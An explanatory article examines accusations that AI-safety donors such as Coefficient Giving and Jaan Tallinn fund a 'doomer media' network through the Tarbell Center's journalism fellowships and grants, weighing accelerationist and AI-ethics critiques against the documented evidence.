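# Accusations that AI-safety donors fund a "doomer media" network

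## What is meant by a "doomer media" network, and who are the donors?

Critics of "doomer media" say that a few wealthy donors, convinced that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity, fund a network of reporters, media outlets and quoted experts that spreads this fear. "Doomer" is the critics' mostly hostile term for someone who thinks AI may cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

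Readers usually learn about the funding from a brief disclosure. NBC News Clone's *Jared Perlo*, a copy of a reporter's page at the American broadcaster NBC News, has a typical one. It says that Perlo is a fellow covering AI who "is supported by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism", and that NBC alone produces his work. The Tarbell Center is a nonprofit that funds reporters, stories and newsroom projects on AI. Most of its own money comes from donors who worry about AI catastrophe. Disclosures like Perlo's name Tarbell but not these donors, who are the subject of the dispute.

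An October NBC News story, *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), brought that dispute into the open. It reported that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas in the legal fight between OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Elon Musk. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that OpenAI complained privately to NBC because a Tarbell fellow had written the story and one of the groups in it was a Tarbell donor. By November, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, was blaming public distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025).

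### The two camps and the donors

Accelerationists want AI developed quickly with few legal restraints. Tani counts among them the technologists and investors whom OpenAI and the Trump administration champion. They dismiss some of the feared outcomes as science fiction and think private companies are already striking a good balance between safety and the race with China. (Some scholars of AI ethics attack the same donors from another side, on the ground that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is doing now.)

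The donors are motivated by concern about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many of them have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. Roytburg traces the movement to the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Some effective altruists came to believe that preventing pandemics, nuclear war or runaway AI should take priority over short-term causes, a view known as longtermism. Others give to malaria prevention or farm-animal welfare, so the EA label alone does not show what a donor thinks about AI.

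Tarbell's largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Alexander Berger is its chief executive, and Tuna and Moskovitz supply most of its money, though the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, one of the clearest statements of the accusation, says that Moskovitz runs it. Coefficient Giving's communications director writes in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that for most of its history the organisation worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". In 2023 Moskovitz signed a public statement that "mitigating the risk of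 extinction from AI should be a global priority".

Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has worked on AI safety since 2015 and lists it among more than a dozen causes it funds, including malaria vaccine trials, housing reform and lead poisoning.

Coefficient Giving says it changed its name because it no longer works mainly for one couple. Donors other than Good Ventures gave over $100 million through it in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025. People also confused it with better-known organisations, and the "open" in its old name came from an early habit of publishing notes on nearly every conversation with an expert, which it says did not scale. Tani reports that critical coverage, above all a series in Politico, had bothered the organisation, and that it hired political communications staff and renamed itself in the same months. The leadership was debating a new name by February 2025, well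 before the row over NBC, but Politico's reporting goes back to 2023, so the dates fit either account. Grants under both names come from the same organisation.

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of AI-safety grants, lists Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune as a co-founder of Skype, as the second-largest donor. Civic Tech Field Guide's entry of the same name doesn't list Tallinn but lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he does much of his giving. These are very probably the same gifts, so adding the two lists together would count them twice. The Washington Examiner names Andrew Critch as one of the fund's co-founders.

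The Future of Life Institute, the donor in the NBC story, is a nonprofit devoted to warning about AI risks. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, founded it with Tallinn and others. According to the Washington Examiner, Open Philanthropy has funded the institute, which has funded Tarbell. The EA Infrastructure Fund, the remaining large donor, pools gifts from many people, and its managers choose which projects in and around the movement to support.

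Critics often name more donors. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped organisations concerned with human extinction from AI, also lists Vitalik Buterin, creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the exchange FTX. Both men are part of the wider argument about who funds AI safety. Neither appears in Civic Tech Field Guide's list of Tarbell donors, which includes some quite small donors.

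### How Tarbell's money reaches a story

The Tarbell Fellowship started as a project of Training for Good, a careers organisation that came out of the incubator Charity Entrepreneurship in 2021. Its announcement *Applications for the 2023 Tarbell Fellowship now open* called for early-career journalists "intent on improving the world" and gave global poverty and existential risks as sample subjects. The programme has since narrowed its focus to AI.

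Under the 2027–28 timetable in Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, applicants do a work test, then interview with Tarbell and later with newsrooms, and the selection is final in late March. Tarbell therefore decides which candidates a newsroom meets, and the newsroom has a say in which ones it takes. From June, the fellows take a full-time remote course in AI and journalism, with guest lectures and graded assignments, and then attend a week-long summit. In September, each joins a newsroom as a reporter for nine months, with the possibility of another year. Past hosts include CBS News, *Time* and *MIT Technology Review*.

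Tarbell pays its fellows $75,000 to $120,000, and senior fellows up to $135,000, whereas the class of 2025 got stipends of at most $50,000. The newsroom gains a reporter without paying the salary, which accelerationists describe as free labour.

People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media told Tani that fellows work under the guidance of the publication's own editors. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, says that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". A rule that gives funders no say in assignments, angles or publication is called an editorial firewall. The people at the newsrooms would not speak on the record, so the public evidence for the firewall is, so far, Tarbell's word and that of unnamed insiders. Hosts can also end an agreement early. Semafor, Tani's own employer, took a fellow in 2025 and ended the agreement after several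 weeks without publishing anything by them.

The Tarbell Center has changed how it describes the fellows it wants. On a forum for effective altruists, it described the ideal applicants for its 2025 class as people "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence", and recommended journalism as a neglected career for those who want to reduce such risks. A year later, Tarbell's *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* described the ideal applicants as "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence", and no longer called journalism a neglected career. Tarbell's website, as quoted by the Washington Examiner, promises selection on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". That promise fits the 2026 call better than the 2025 one, which is hard to reconcile with it.

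A reporting grant is much smaller and pays for a piece of work rather than a person's year. Grants range from $1,000 to $20,000 for original reporting on AI in an established outlet and are open to freelancers and staff reporters, according to *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a notice from the Society of Environmental Journalists. Tarbell sets the focus areas, such as AI policy or AI in the military, and a panel of journalists judges the proposals. Even The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a scornful account of the scheme, reports Tarbell's assurances that its staff never see a story before publication and that every funded piece carries a disclosure. The panel does have ties to Tarbell. Creative Writing News names five of the judges, including Shakeel Hashim, who edits a publication that Tarbell owns, and Casey Newton, who co-hosts a show that Tarbell funds.

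That show, "Machine Gods", is funded by Tarbell's newest programme, which gives grants to whole newsrooms and media ventures. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, first reported the programme in October 2026 and called Tarbell "close to the AI safety movement". "Machine Gods" received $480,000, and a reporting team at NPR, the American public radio network, received $250,000, according to Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*. Under this programme, Tarbell chooses the organisation, team or series to fund, but not the reporter or the story, and the recipient makes the editorial decisions. Tarbell's published priorities include lobbying by AI companies, developments in China and effects on jobs, as well as AI's "transformative potential".

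*Transformer*, which Hashim edits, is a different case because Tarbell, the funded body, publishes it directly rather than through an outside newsroom. Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Under Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, funders neither choose nor review stories, the editors are also independent of Tarbell, and reporters disclose the tie when they write about a funder. The publication is also open about its point of view. Its editors see a "non-negligible chance" that society is close to building AI that would radically reshape it, possibly with society-wide risks, and they cover the subject "through that lens". Because *Transformer* does not present itself as neutral about this prospect, it offers little evidence on whether donors tilt neutral newsrooms.

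### Five claims inside one accusation

The accusation contains at least five claims, which need different evidence, but people who make it and people who reject it tend to argue about it as a whole.

The simplest claim is that a funding link exists, meaning a documented payment from a donor to an outlet, programme or journalist, direct or through an intermediary. Grant databases, tax filings and recipients' own donor lists can establish such a link, but these records lag behind payments. The Washington Examiner could not find the Future of Life Institute's gift to Tarbell in the institute's latest tax filing, which ran to the end of 2023, and concluded that the payment came later. A funding link also does not show that the donor was paying for AI coverage. In June 2025 Open Philanthropy made a grant to The Argument, a centre-left outlet, for journalism on "abundance, progress, and economic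 growth". The Argument has since run pieces critical of AI companies.

Another claim is that donors select people and subjects. A funder can influence the news by choosing whom to pay, even if it never speaks to them again, and a firewall does not prevent this selection effect. The blogger Stephen Downes writes that Tarbell "has already exercised its influence through the selection of fellowship winners". Calls for applicants and lists of priorities are relevant evidence, but a comparison of the applicants Tarbell accepted with those it rejected would be better. The donors choose Tarbell, while Tarbell and the newsrooms choose the fellows, so a critic who says that the donors pick the reporters has to show that the donors' preferences still shape the choice of fellows.

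The claim that donors affect content means that stories came out differently because of the money. An email asking for a new angle would prove it. Without such an email, one could compare the topics and framing of funded reporters' stories with those of unfunded colleagues on the same beat. Framing is what a story presents as the problem, its cause and its remedy. Counting the funded reporters' topics is not enough, because most AI reporters may be writing about the same things.

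Coordinated messaging is a stronger charge. It means that several speakers have arranged to advance an agreed message, and evidence for it would be some trace of that arrangement, such as a shared brief or a contract containing talking points. Weiss-Blatt considers the organisations on her map a top-down movement. Roytburg observes that they share similar language but not necessarily coordination, and people who read the same papers and fear the same outcome often sound alike without coordinating. Personal ties are also weak evidence. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's director of communications, was once executive editor of *Time*, which has hosted four Tarbell fellows. That connection would be relevant to an investigation, but it does not show that there was an agreed message.

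The claim that the funded work changed public opinion is the hardest to establish from financial records. Proving it would require polls taken over time, some evidence that the people whose views changed had seen the work, and a way to rule out other causes, including their own experience of AI.

Evidence that a funder pays journalists does not prove that it coordinates their coverage. Suppose a foundation worried about floods pays the salaries of two reporters at different newspapers, and both publish stories about a cracked dam in the same week. The foundation's staff may have called both reporters and settled the message and the date. Or an engineer's report on the dam may have come out that Monday, and each reporter's editor may have assigned a story on it, as did editors at papers that received no flood money. The payments and the two articles would be the same in either case, so proving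 coordination would require evidence of the calls.

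## What do accelerationist and industry-aligned critics claim?

The accelerationists' charge predates the row over NBC News by more than two years, and at first it had little to do with newsrooms. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that borrowed an idea from economists about Prohibition in the United States. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because it gave them a business. Andreessen's Baptists sincerely believe AI is dangerous, while his bootleggers are executives who would make more money if regulation kept start-ups and open-source rivals out of the market. He suspected that salaried experts on AI risk were also bootleggers, "paid to be doomers", and argued that readers should discount what they say.

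Andreessen argued from incentives and produced no grant records. A salary gives a researcher a reason to keep finding the problem serious, but people who already feared AI were also the most likely to apply for such jobs, so the belief may have come before the pay. The argument also applies to Andreessen, whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies and has contributed to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that opposes strict AI rules. According to *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, other contributors include Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir.

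### Politico's money trail

In October 2023, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries. Three senators who led the Democratic majority leader's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

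Later critics said journalism followed the same pattern, in which a donor pays an intermediary, which pays a fellow who works inside an institution that the public takes to be independent. The defence was also similar. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not pursue particular policy goals or send fellows to particular offices, and Senate staff said fellows worked under senior aides.

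As with Tarbell, the evidence that supports the critics concerns how fellows are selected. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said that they did not screen candidates for belief in long-term AI risk. Yet in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also wrote that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer includes this language. This evidence makes a selection effect plausible, but Politico did not report that the donor had instructed any fellow.

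The closest thing to a concerted campaign in Politico's account is an April 2023 email from Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation think tank, to several people in the Omidyar Network. He sent them a plan to require companies to get a government license to work on advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, and he asked the email's recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND, which received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy for AI research that same month, said the plan was simply unfinished. The email shows discreet lobbying by an employee of a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded, but it does not show that Open Philanthropy asked for the lobbying, and no journalist was involved.

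The main critics in Politico's reporting were not accelerationists. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to extinction would crowd out rules against bias, misinformation and invasions of privacy, and that licensing would entrench a few large companies. She wanted Congress to regulate the industry more effectively, whereas the accelerationists who took up Politico's findings wanted less regulation. A second Politico report, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, said that money from Open Philanthropy and similar groups had given the movement "significant leverage" over the debate in Washington. Neither camp disputed that the fellows were welcome because Congress had too few staff who understood the technology. Newsrooms that cannot afford another reporter are in a similar position.

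### Weiss-Blatt's map

Nirit Weiss-Blatt combined these separate findings into a theory about the whole field. She writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, and her evident stake in the dispute is as an author. In December 2023 she published a map of what she calls the "AI existential risk" ecosystem. That month she also summed up her case in *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, an article for the technology blog Techdirt. The article put the ecosystem's funding at half a billion dollars since 2014.

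In her account, that money built organisations whose ideas would otherwise have stayed marginal, and two of them produced the open letters that dominated the year. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, followed with the statement on extinction that Moskovitz signed. The press covered both letters heavily, opinion pages filled with doomsday predictions, and lobbyists took the same claims to politicians. Weiss-Blatt calls this arrangement a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" (x-risk is short for existential risk).

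The funding behind the two letters only partly fits her theory. By her figures, Open Philanthropy supplied over 90% of the Center for AI Safety's funds. But she says that nearly 90% of the Future of Life Institute's money came from Elon Musk, who is not one of the effective altruist funders in her total and had his own AI company. She adds that many people who signed the institute's letter did not believe in an existential risk and wanted to draw attention to other problems.

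Her chronology also includes causes that did not depend on grants. She says a turning point came in February 2023, when the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose had a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. She also quotes the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, on how news outlets try to outdo one another once a panic has begun. If that is right, some of the alarm would have appeared without any donor money.

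Weiss-Blatt compiled the half-billion-dollar total from funders' websites and public grant databases. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, with further sums from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, another effective altruist fund. She left out spending on nearer-term problems such as jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation. The total is therefore a reasonable estimate of what these funders spent on existential risk from AI, but not of what they spent on media, because it includes laboratory experiments as well as press campaigns.

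By November 2025 her total had passed $1 billion, which Roytburg describes as money for efforts "to study or mitigate" the risk. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since the earlier one covers grants by effective altruist organisations and the later one covers a circle of philanthropists that includes Vitalik Buterin. The increase probably comes partly from two years of new grants and partly from a wider count.

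The map includes hundreds of separate entities, among them university laboratories, think tanks, nonprofits and blogs. A shared concern with existential risk seems to be enough for inclusion, whether or not the members work together. Weiss-Blatt concludes from this that the "inflated ecosystem" is not a grassroots movement but "a top down one."

"Top down" could mean that a few rich people supply most of the money, or that they decide what everyone says. Weiss-Blatt's records support the first meaning quite well. They also support the word "inflated", because a field with a billion dollars can employ far more people than one that depends on volunteers. Donors also affect which groups survive by renewing some grants and ending others. A list of groups and their funders cannot prove the second meaning, which amounts to coordinated messaging.

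Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a blog sympathetic to effective altruism, told Roytburg that the network is "more fragmented and less sinister" than Weiss-Blatt and Sacks claim. He is a supporter with no inside knowledge of the movement's grant-making, so his account of how it operates doesn't settle much. He makes a stronger case when he points out that AI developers themselves put the probability of extinction at a few per cent, and that the agreement of some wealthy people "isn't an argument against it". But this doesn't rebut Weiss-Blatt's point about money, because a well-founded fear can still owe its prominence to donors.

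Weiss-Blatt's later work contains evidence for both sides. In December 2025 she described Stop AI, a San Francisco Bay Area protest group with four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers, as loosely organised and grassroots, without the billionaire funding common elsewhere in the ecosystem. Stop AI is a small exception, but its members held the most extreme version of the belief in AI doom without being paid for it.

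Weiss-Blatt's best evidence of coordination came a few months later. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, co-founded by Tristan Harris, partly for "messaging cohesion within the AI X-risk [existential risk] community". A donor who pays for cohesion wants the groups to sound more alike, but the wording also suggests that they did not yet sound alike enough. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that a well-oiled machine already existed in 2023. The money also went to an advocacy group, which people expect to promote a message, rather than to a newsroom.

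She also argues, in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, that the movement's founders planned from the start to use global poverty to recruit people and then move them on to AI. Her evidence is mostly forum posts from 2011 to 2020. In one, an influential member advises a careers group to talk about "lives saved" in public and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". In another, from 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander, who supports AI-safety charities, agrees that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".

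These posts are evidence that prominent effective altruists thought about their public image and were sometimes less than candid. But they are weak evidence for the accusation about the media, because the strategy they describe is to keep AI risk out of the public eye. To show a plan to spread fear, someone would need to find when the strategy changed from silence to publicity, and who decided to change it. The charity was also not just a facade. The New York Post, which is hostile to the movement, reports that GiveWell received over $175 million from Moskovitz in a single year.

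### The White House takes up the charge

The accusation gained official backing in October 2025, when Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI and former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, attacked an "AI safety industrial complex" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). He accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through their influence in California. He also described effective altruists and the safety lobby as traditional allies of the left who were angry at losing power.

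The same month, Sacks accused the AI company Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. Anthropic, which presents itself as the safety-conscious AI developer, had opposed an administration-backed proposal to block state AI laws for a decade. It was also the only major AI developer to support SB 53, a California law that requires more transparency from leading AI companies.

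Sacks and Krishnan therefore made these remarks during a fight over legislation in which Anthropic opposed them. Sacks also has a venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. Anthropic's defenders had interests of their own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained of "inaccurate claims" about its policies and stressed how much he agreed with Vice President JD Vance. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys", and by his own account his venture firm has invested in it.

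Krishnan's description of a left-wing lobby is out of date. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that by April 2026 a declaration on AI policy had drawn support from Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right and Bernie Sanders and Ralph Nader on the left. Cumming has an interest in advertising this breadth, but the names are public. The alliance extends beyond the donors' own concerns, since its new members do not necessarily share the fear of extinction.

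In November 2025 Sacks went further, using Weiss-Blatt's research to describe a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He claimed that Open Philanthropy's grants had bought a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI, and that this "propaganda money" explained why Americans were so much warier of AI than people in China. Sacks treated the money Weiss-Blatt had counted, which was for studying and reducing a risk, as money for persuading the public, and he offered no breakdown to justify this. He also named Bankman-Fried as a backer. FTX collapsed in late 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared and before either open letter, so Bankman-Fried's money could have helped set up organisations but could not have paid for most of what the public has since heard from them.

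Roytburg quotes an Open Philanthropy spokesperson, who said that scientific and technological progress had "drastically improved human well-being" and that much of the organisation's work therefore focused on it. The spokesperson added that AI could speed up science and economic growth but "also poses some unprecedented risks", that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view, and that Open Philanthropy supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work to help manage those risks". This answers the suggestion that the donor is against technology. It does not address how much of the donor's money goes to persuasion, for which a figure would have been more useful than a statement of values.

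### From congressional offices to newsrooms

The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, applied the accusation first to Congress and then, within a few weeks, to journalism. In September 2025 it had run a story on Anthropic backers' gifts to Democrats. On 6 November it published an investigation of Horizon that repeated much of what Politico had covered two years earlier. Later that month it published an article on Tarbell that cited the Horizon investigation as a parallel. Tani notes that the Tarbell article appeared around the time he began asking questions about Tarbell for Semafor. The timing may suggest that someone tipped off a friendlier outlet, but Tani does not say so, and reporters often pursue the same story.

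The Washington Examiner based its case on Tarbell's funders and on its own review of the fellows' stories, in which AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects. It also argued that an outside funder can protect one beat in a shrinking newsroom while others lose reporters. NBC announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after it took on a Tarbell fellow whose salary it did not have to pay. The fellowship grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

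The Examiner conceded that the fellows' articles went through the same fact-checking as everyone else's and that some of them described useful applications of AI. It also cited research showing that negative headlines attract more readers, and added that such headlines suit effective altruists. That may be true, but the extra readers also give any editor a commercial reason to run gloomy stories about AI without a donor's help.

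The New York Post's *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists embedded* (May 2026) made a much larger claim, that the movement had placed more than 80 journalists in leading newsrooms "to spread its 'philosophy'". The Post did not say how many came from each programme. The Tarbell classes of 2024 and 2025 total only 23 fellows. Other years would raise the number, but the Post seems to have reached 80 by including other schemes. It names two, the Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network and the Omidyar Network's Reporters in Residence, because the Centre for Effective Altruism endorses them. But the Post itself says that George Soros largely funds the first and that the second belongs to the philanthropic network of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Endorsement does not establish a funding link, so reporters on a Soros-funded grant are poor evidence of what Moskovitz's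 money does.

The Post also defines the movement broadly. It describes "progress studies" and the "Abundance movement" as offshoots of effective altruism, and it presents the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein as the movement's champion. By the Post's own account, Klein's book *Abundance* urges liberals to cut regulations and embrace new technologies, which would be an odd message from a network meant to frighten people about technology.

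Partisan newsletters then repeated the story with less restraint. In June 2026 The Dossier described an "AI Fear Factory" and "hand-picked, salary-funded reporters", and told readers to follow the money to "a left-wing tech billionaire". The funding link it described was accurate, and Tarbell lists it on its website. The term "hand-picked" omits the fact that newsrooms also interview the candidates.

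The next wave of public alarm had no obvious connection with any of these programmes. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation in a very widely shared post. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned that week that leading AI researchers routinely put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Eight days after the Axios report, the Examiner published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), a new investigation that featured Tarbell's fellows. It described the people behind Tarbell as allies of Anthropic, whereas the 2025 article had called them "tech donors" with a "pet issue".

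### Extinction fears or Anthropic's profits?

By the autumn of 2026, the critics had changed their account of the motive from the extreme ideology Weiss-Blatt described in 2023 to a business strategy, in which frightening stories lead to regulation that protects Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Big AI subsidizes the Left* argues that Anthropic encourages states to pass tougher rules whose costs large companies can bear and small ones cannot. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Lowe Doescher, 2026) contends that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate, the company "cannot afford for AI to lose its effective oligopoly". Super PACs with money from Meta and from figures at OpenAI were making a similar case by April, accusing "doomers" of promoting rules that favour Anthropic, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

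Both accounts can be true, which is the point of Andreessen's analogy of Baptists and bootleggers. A donor may sincerely fear extinction while a company profits from the resulting rules, and some of the donors own or have owned stakes in Anthropic. But this combined explanation applies only to rules that safety groups want and that also help Anthropic against its competitors.

Licensing is the best candidate for a policy that would favour the largest AI companies. Raji said in 2023 that only a subset of companies could cope with it. Mike Levine, then Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, answered that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden the richest companies and spare smaller ones, which build less dangerous systems. Politico reported that many experts disputed this. The effect depends on where a law sets its threshold. A high threshold exempts start-ups until they try to catch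 up with the leaders, when the licence becomes an obstacle. However, the company asking for licensing was OpenAI, not Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

Other demands fit the accusation less well. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, puts its obligations on leading developers, including Anthropic. A moratorium, which many of the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map favour, would stop Anthropic and everyone else from training their next models, and no company facing nervous investors would choose that to protect its revenue.

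The supposed beneficiary has also changed. Politico's 2023 report treated OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies that stood to gain from Open Philanthropy's network. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Altman had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016. OpenAI has since largely dropped out of the accusation. In the meantime, it complained to NBC about Tarbell, and one of its co-founders put money into a super PAC on the accelerationist side. Political alignment seems to explain the change better than any new discovery about who gains from regulation.

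A more direct problem for the critics is that safety groups have since attacked Anthropic themselves. On 18 November 2026, ahead of Anthropic's stock market flotation, the Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed an open letter against the company. By Weiss-Blatt's figures, the center once got over 90% of its money from Open Philanthropy. The letter, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors and of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". Sacks had said very nearly the same thing a year earlier. The signatories include Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Tristan Harris, whose organisation received the grant for "messaging cohesion", and Guillaume Verdon, one of the best-known accelerationists.

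The grantees' letter is strong evidence against the claim that the network as a whole works for Anthropic. It does not show the donors' motives, though, and Coefficient Giving could still favour a company that some of its grantees attack. To support the narrower claim about journalism, a critic would have to show that funded reporters treat Anthropic more gently than its rivals. The Post says that they "frequently endorse" the company but cites no article in which one of them does. Tani, who thinks editors should be wary of taking Tarbell's money, found that some of the fellows' scoops were critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

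## What do AI-ethics scholars claim?

Many scholars of AI ethics already shared Deborah Raji's fear that attention to extinction would crowd out rules against bias and invasions of privacy. They study harms that AI systems cause now, such as hiring software that marks down candidates unlike past employees, or face recognition that leads police to arrest the wrong person. Several attack the same donors as the accelerationists. Both groups also suspect that large AI companies profit from talk of extinction, but disagree about how. Accelerationists expect it to lead to strict rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. The ethics scholars expect it to make the companies' products sound far more powerful than they are, and to lead to rules that are weak or address imaginary machines.

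### Money and the research agenda

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who says Google fired her over a paper on the dangers of large language models, argued against the donors in a Wired essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*. It appeared on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it predates almost all the coverage that critics now blame on donors.

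Gebru argues that rich people who believed AI could destroy humanity funded both research on safe AI and companies that hoped to build it themselves. Those companies were aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. In 2020 one of them, OpenAI, released the language model GPT-3, and competitors rushed to build larger ones. She writes that the resulting products spread hateful text and disinformation and harm people in marginalised groups.

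She concludes that "research priorities follow the funding." Her evidence is mostly a list of payments. Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and others committed $1 billion to OpenAI. Anthropic, by her account, raised $704 million in 2021, mostly from Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried's charity sponsored a workshop advertising $100,000 in best-paper awards at a leading machine-learning conference, and other effective altruist grants paid for recruitment at universities.

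The payments show that these donors could influence the field, but not how it would have developed without them. One of Gebru's examples is Galactica, a Meta model that produced encyclopedia entries on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta did not need effective altruists' money to build it. She says Meta had joined a race that OpenAI started, which is plausible but hard to test. She also accuses the donors of speeding AI up, whereas Sacks accuses them of frightening people away from it. Gebru and Sacks could both be partly right, since some of the donors both paid for warnings about AI and invested in Anthropic.

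An article in Transformer, a publication that the donors fund, supports part of Gebru's argument. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that since January 2024 Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. It says that effective altruists dominate AI safety, partly because they took the risk seriously early, and that people who share funders, offices and friends can mistake groupthink for truth. But AI safety is a small part of AI research, so this doesn't establish her larger claim that the donors set the direction of the whole field.

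### Selling longtermism

Gebru does not accuse reporters in her essay. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the longtermist movement before turning against it, gives the press a larger role in *Selling “longtermism”* (Torres 2022), an article for the online magazine Salon. Torres describes two phases of persuasion. In the first, longtermists won over billionaires and people in government. The second was a "media blitz" in 2022 around William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, with articles by or about him in the *New York Times*, the *New Yorker*, the *Guardian*, the BBC and *Time*.

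Much of Torres's evidence comes from a forum where effective altruists discuss strategy. In 2019 MacAskill compared two definitions of longtermism there. He thought the stronger one, that people should care most about long-run outcomes, was probably right. But he favoured the weaker one, that such outcomes deserve particular concern, because it would appeal to more of the public. Another writer advised the movement to "reach good communicators and thought leaders early and get them onside". The Centre for Effective Altruism's guide to dealing with journalists recommended a positive tone without overselling.

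These documents show that the movement thought hard about its image. They do not show payments to any of the outlets, and publishers routinely seek coverage for a new book. Some of Torres's other points are guesses about motive. MacAskill said he left the prospect of vast numbers of digital people out of his book for lack of space, but Torres suspects he feared it would sound crazy. Torres also has the impression that Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six because that figure is alarming enough to attract money without making the cause look hopeless.

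The forum advised avoiding needless controversy, moralising as little as possible and looking like "something society obviously regards as good", so the publicity Torres describes also differs from a campaign of fear.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Torres and Gebru then widened the accusation from one movement to seven. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The list combines hopes for technology, such as enhancing human beings, settling space and building superhuman minds, with communities devoted to better reasoning and more efficient charity. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Gebru and Torres argue that the pursuit of AGI grew out of these ideas, which they trace to twentieth-century eugenics.

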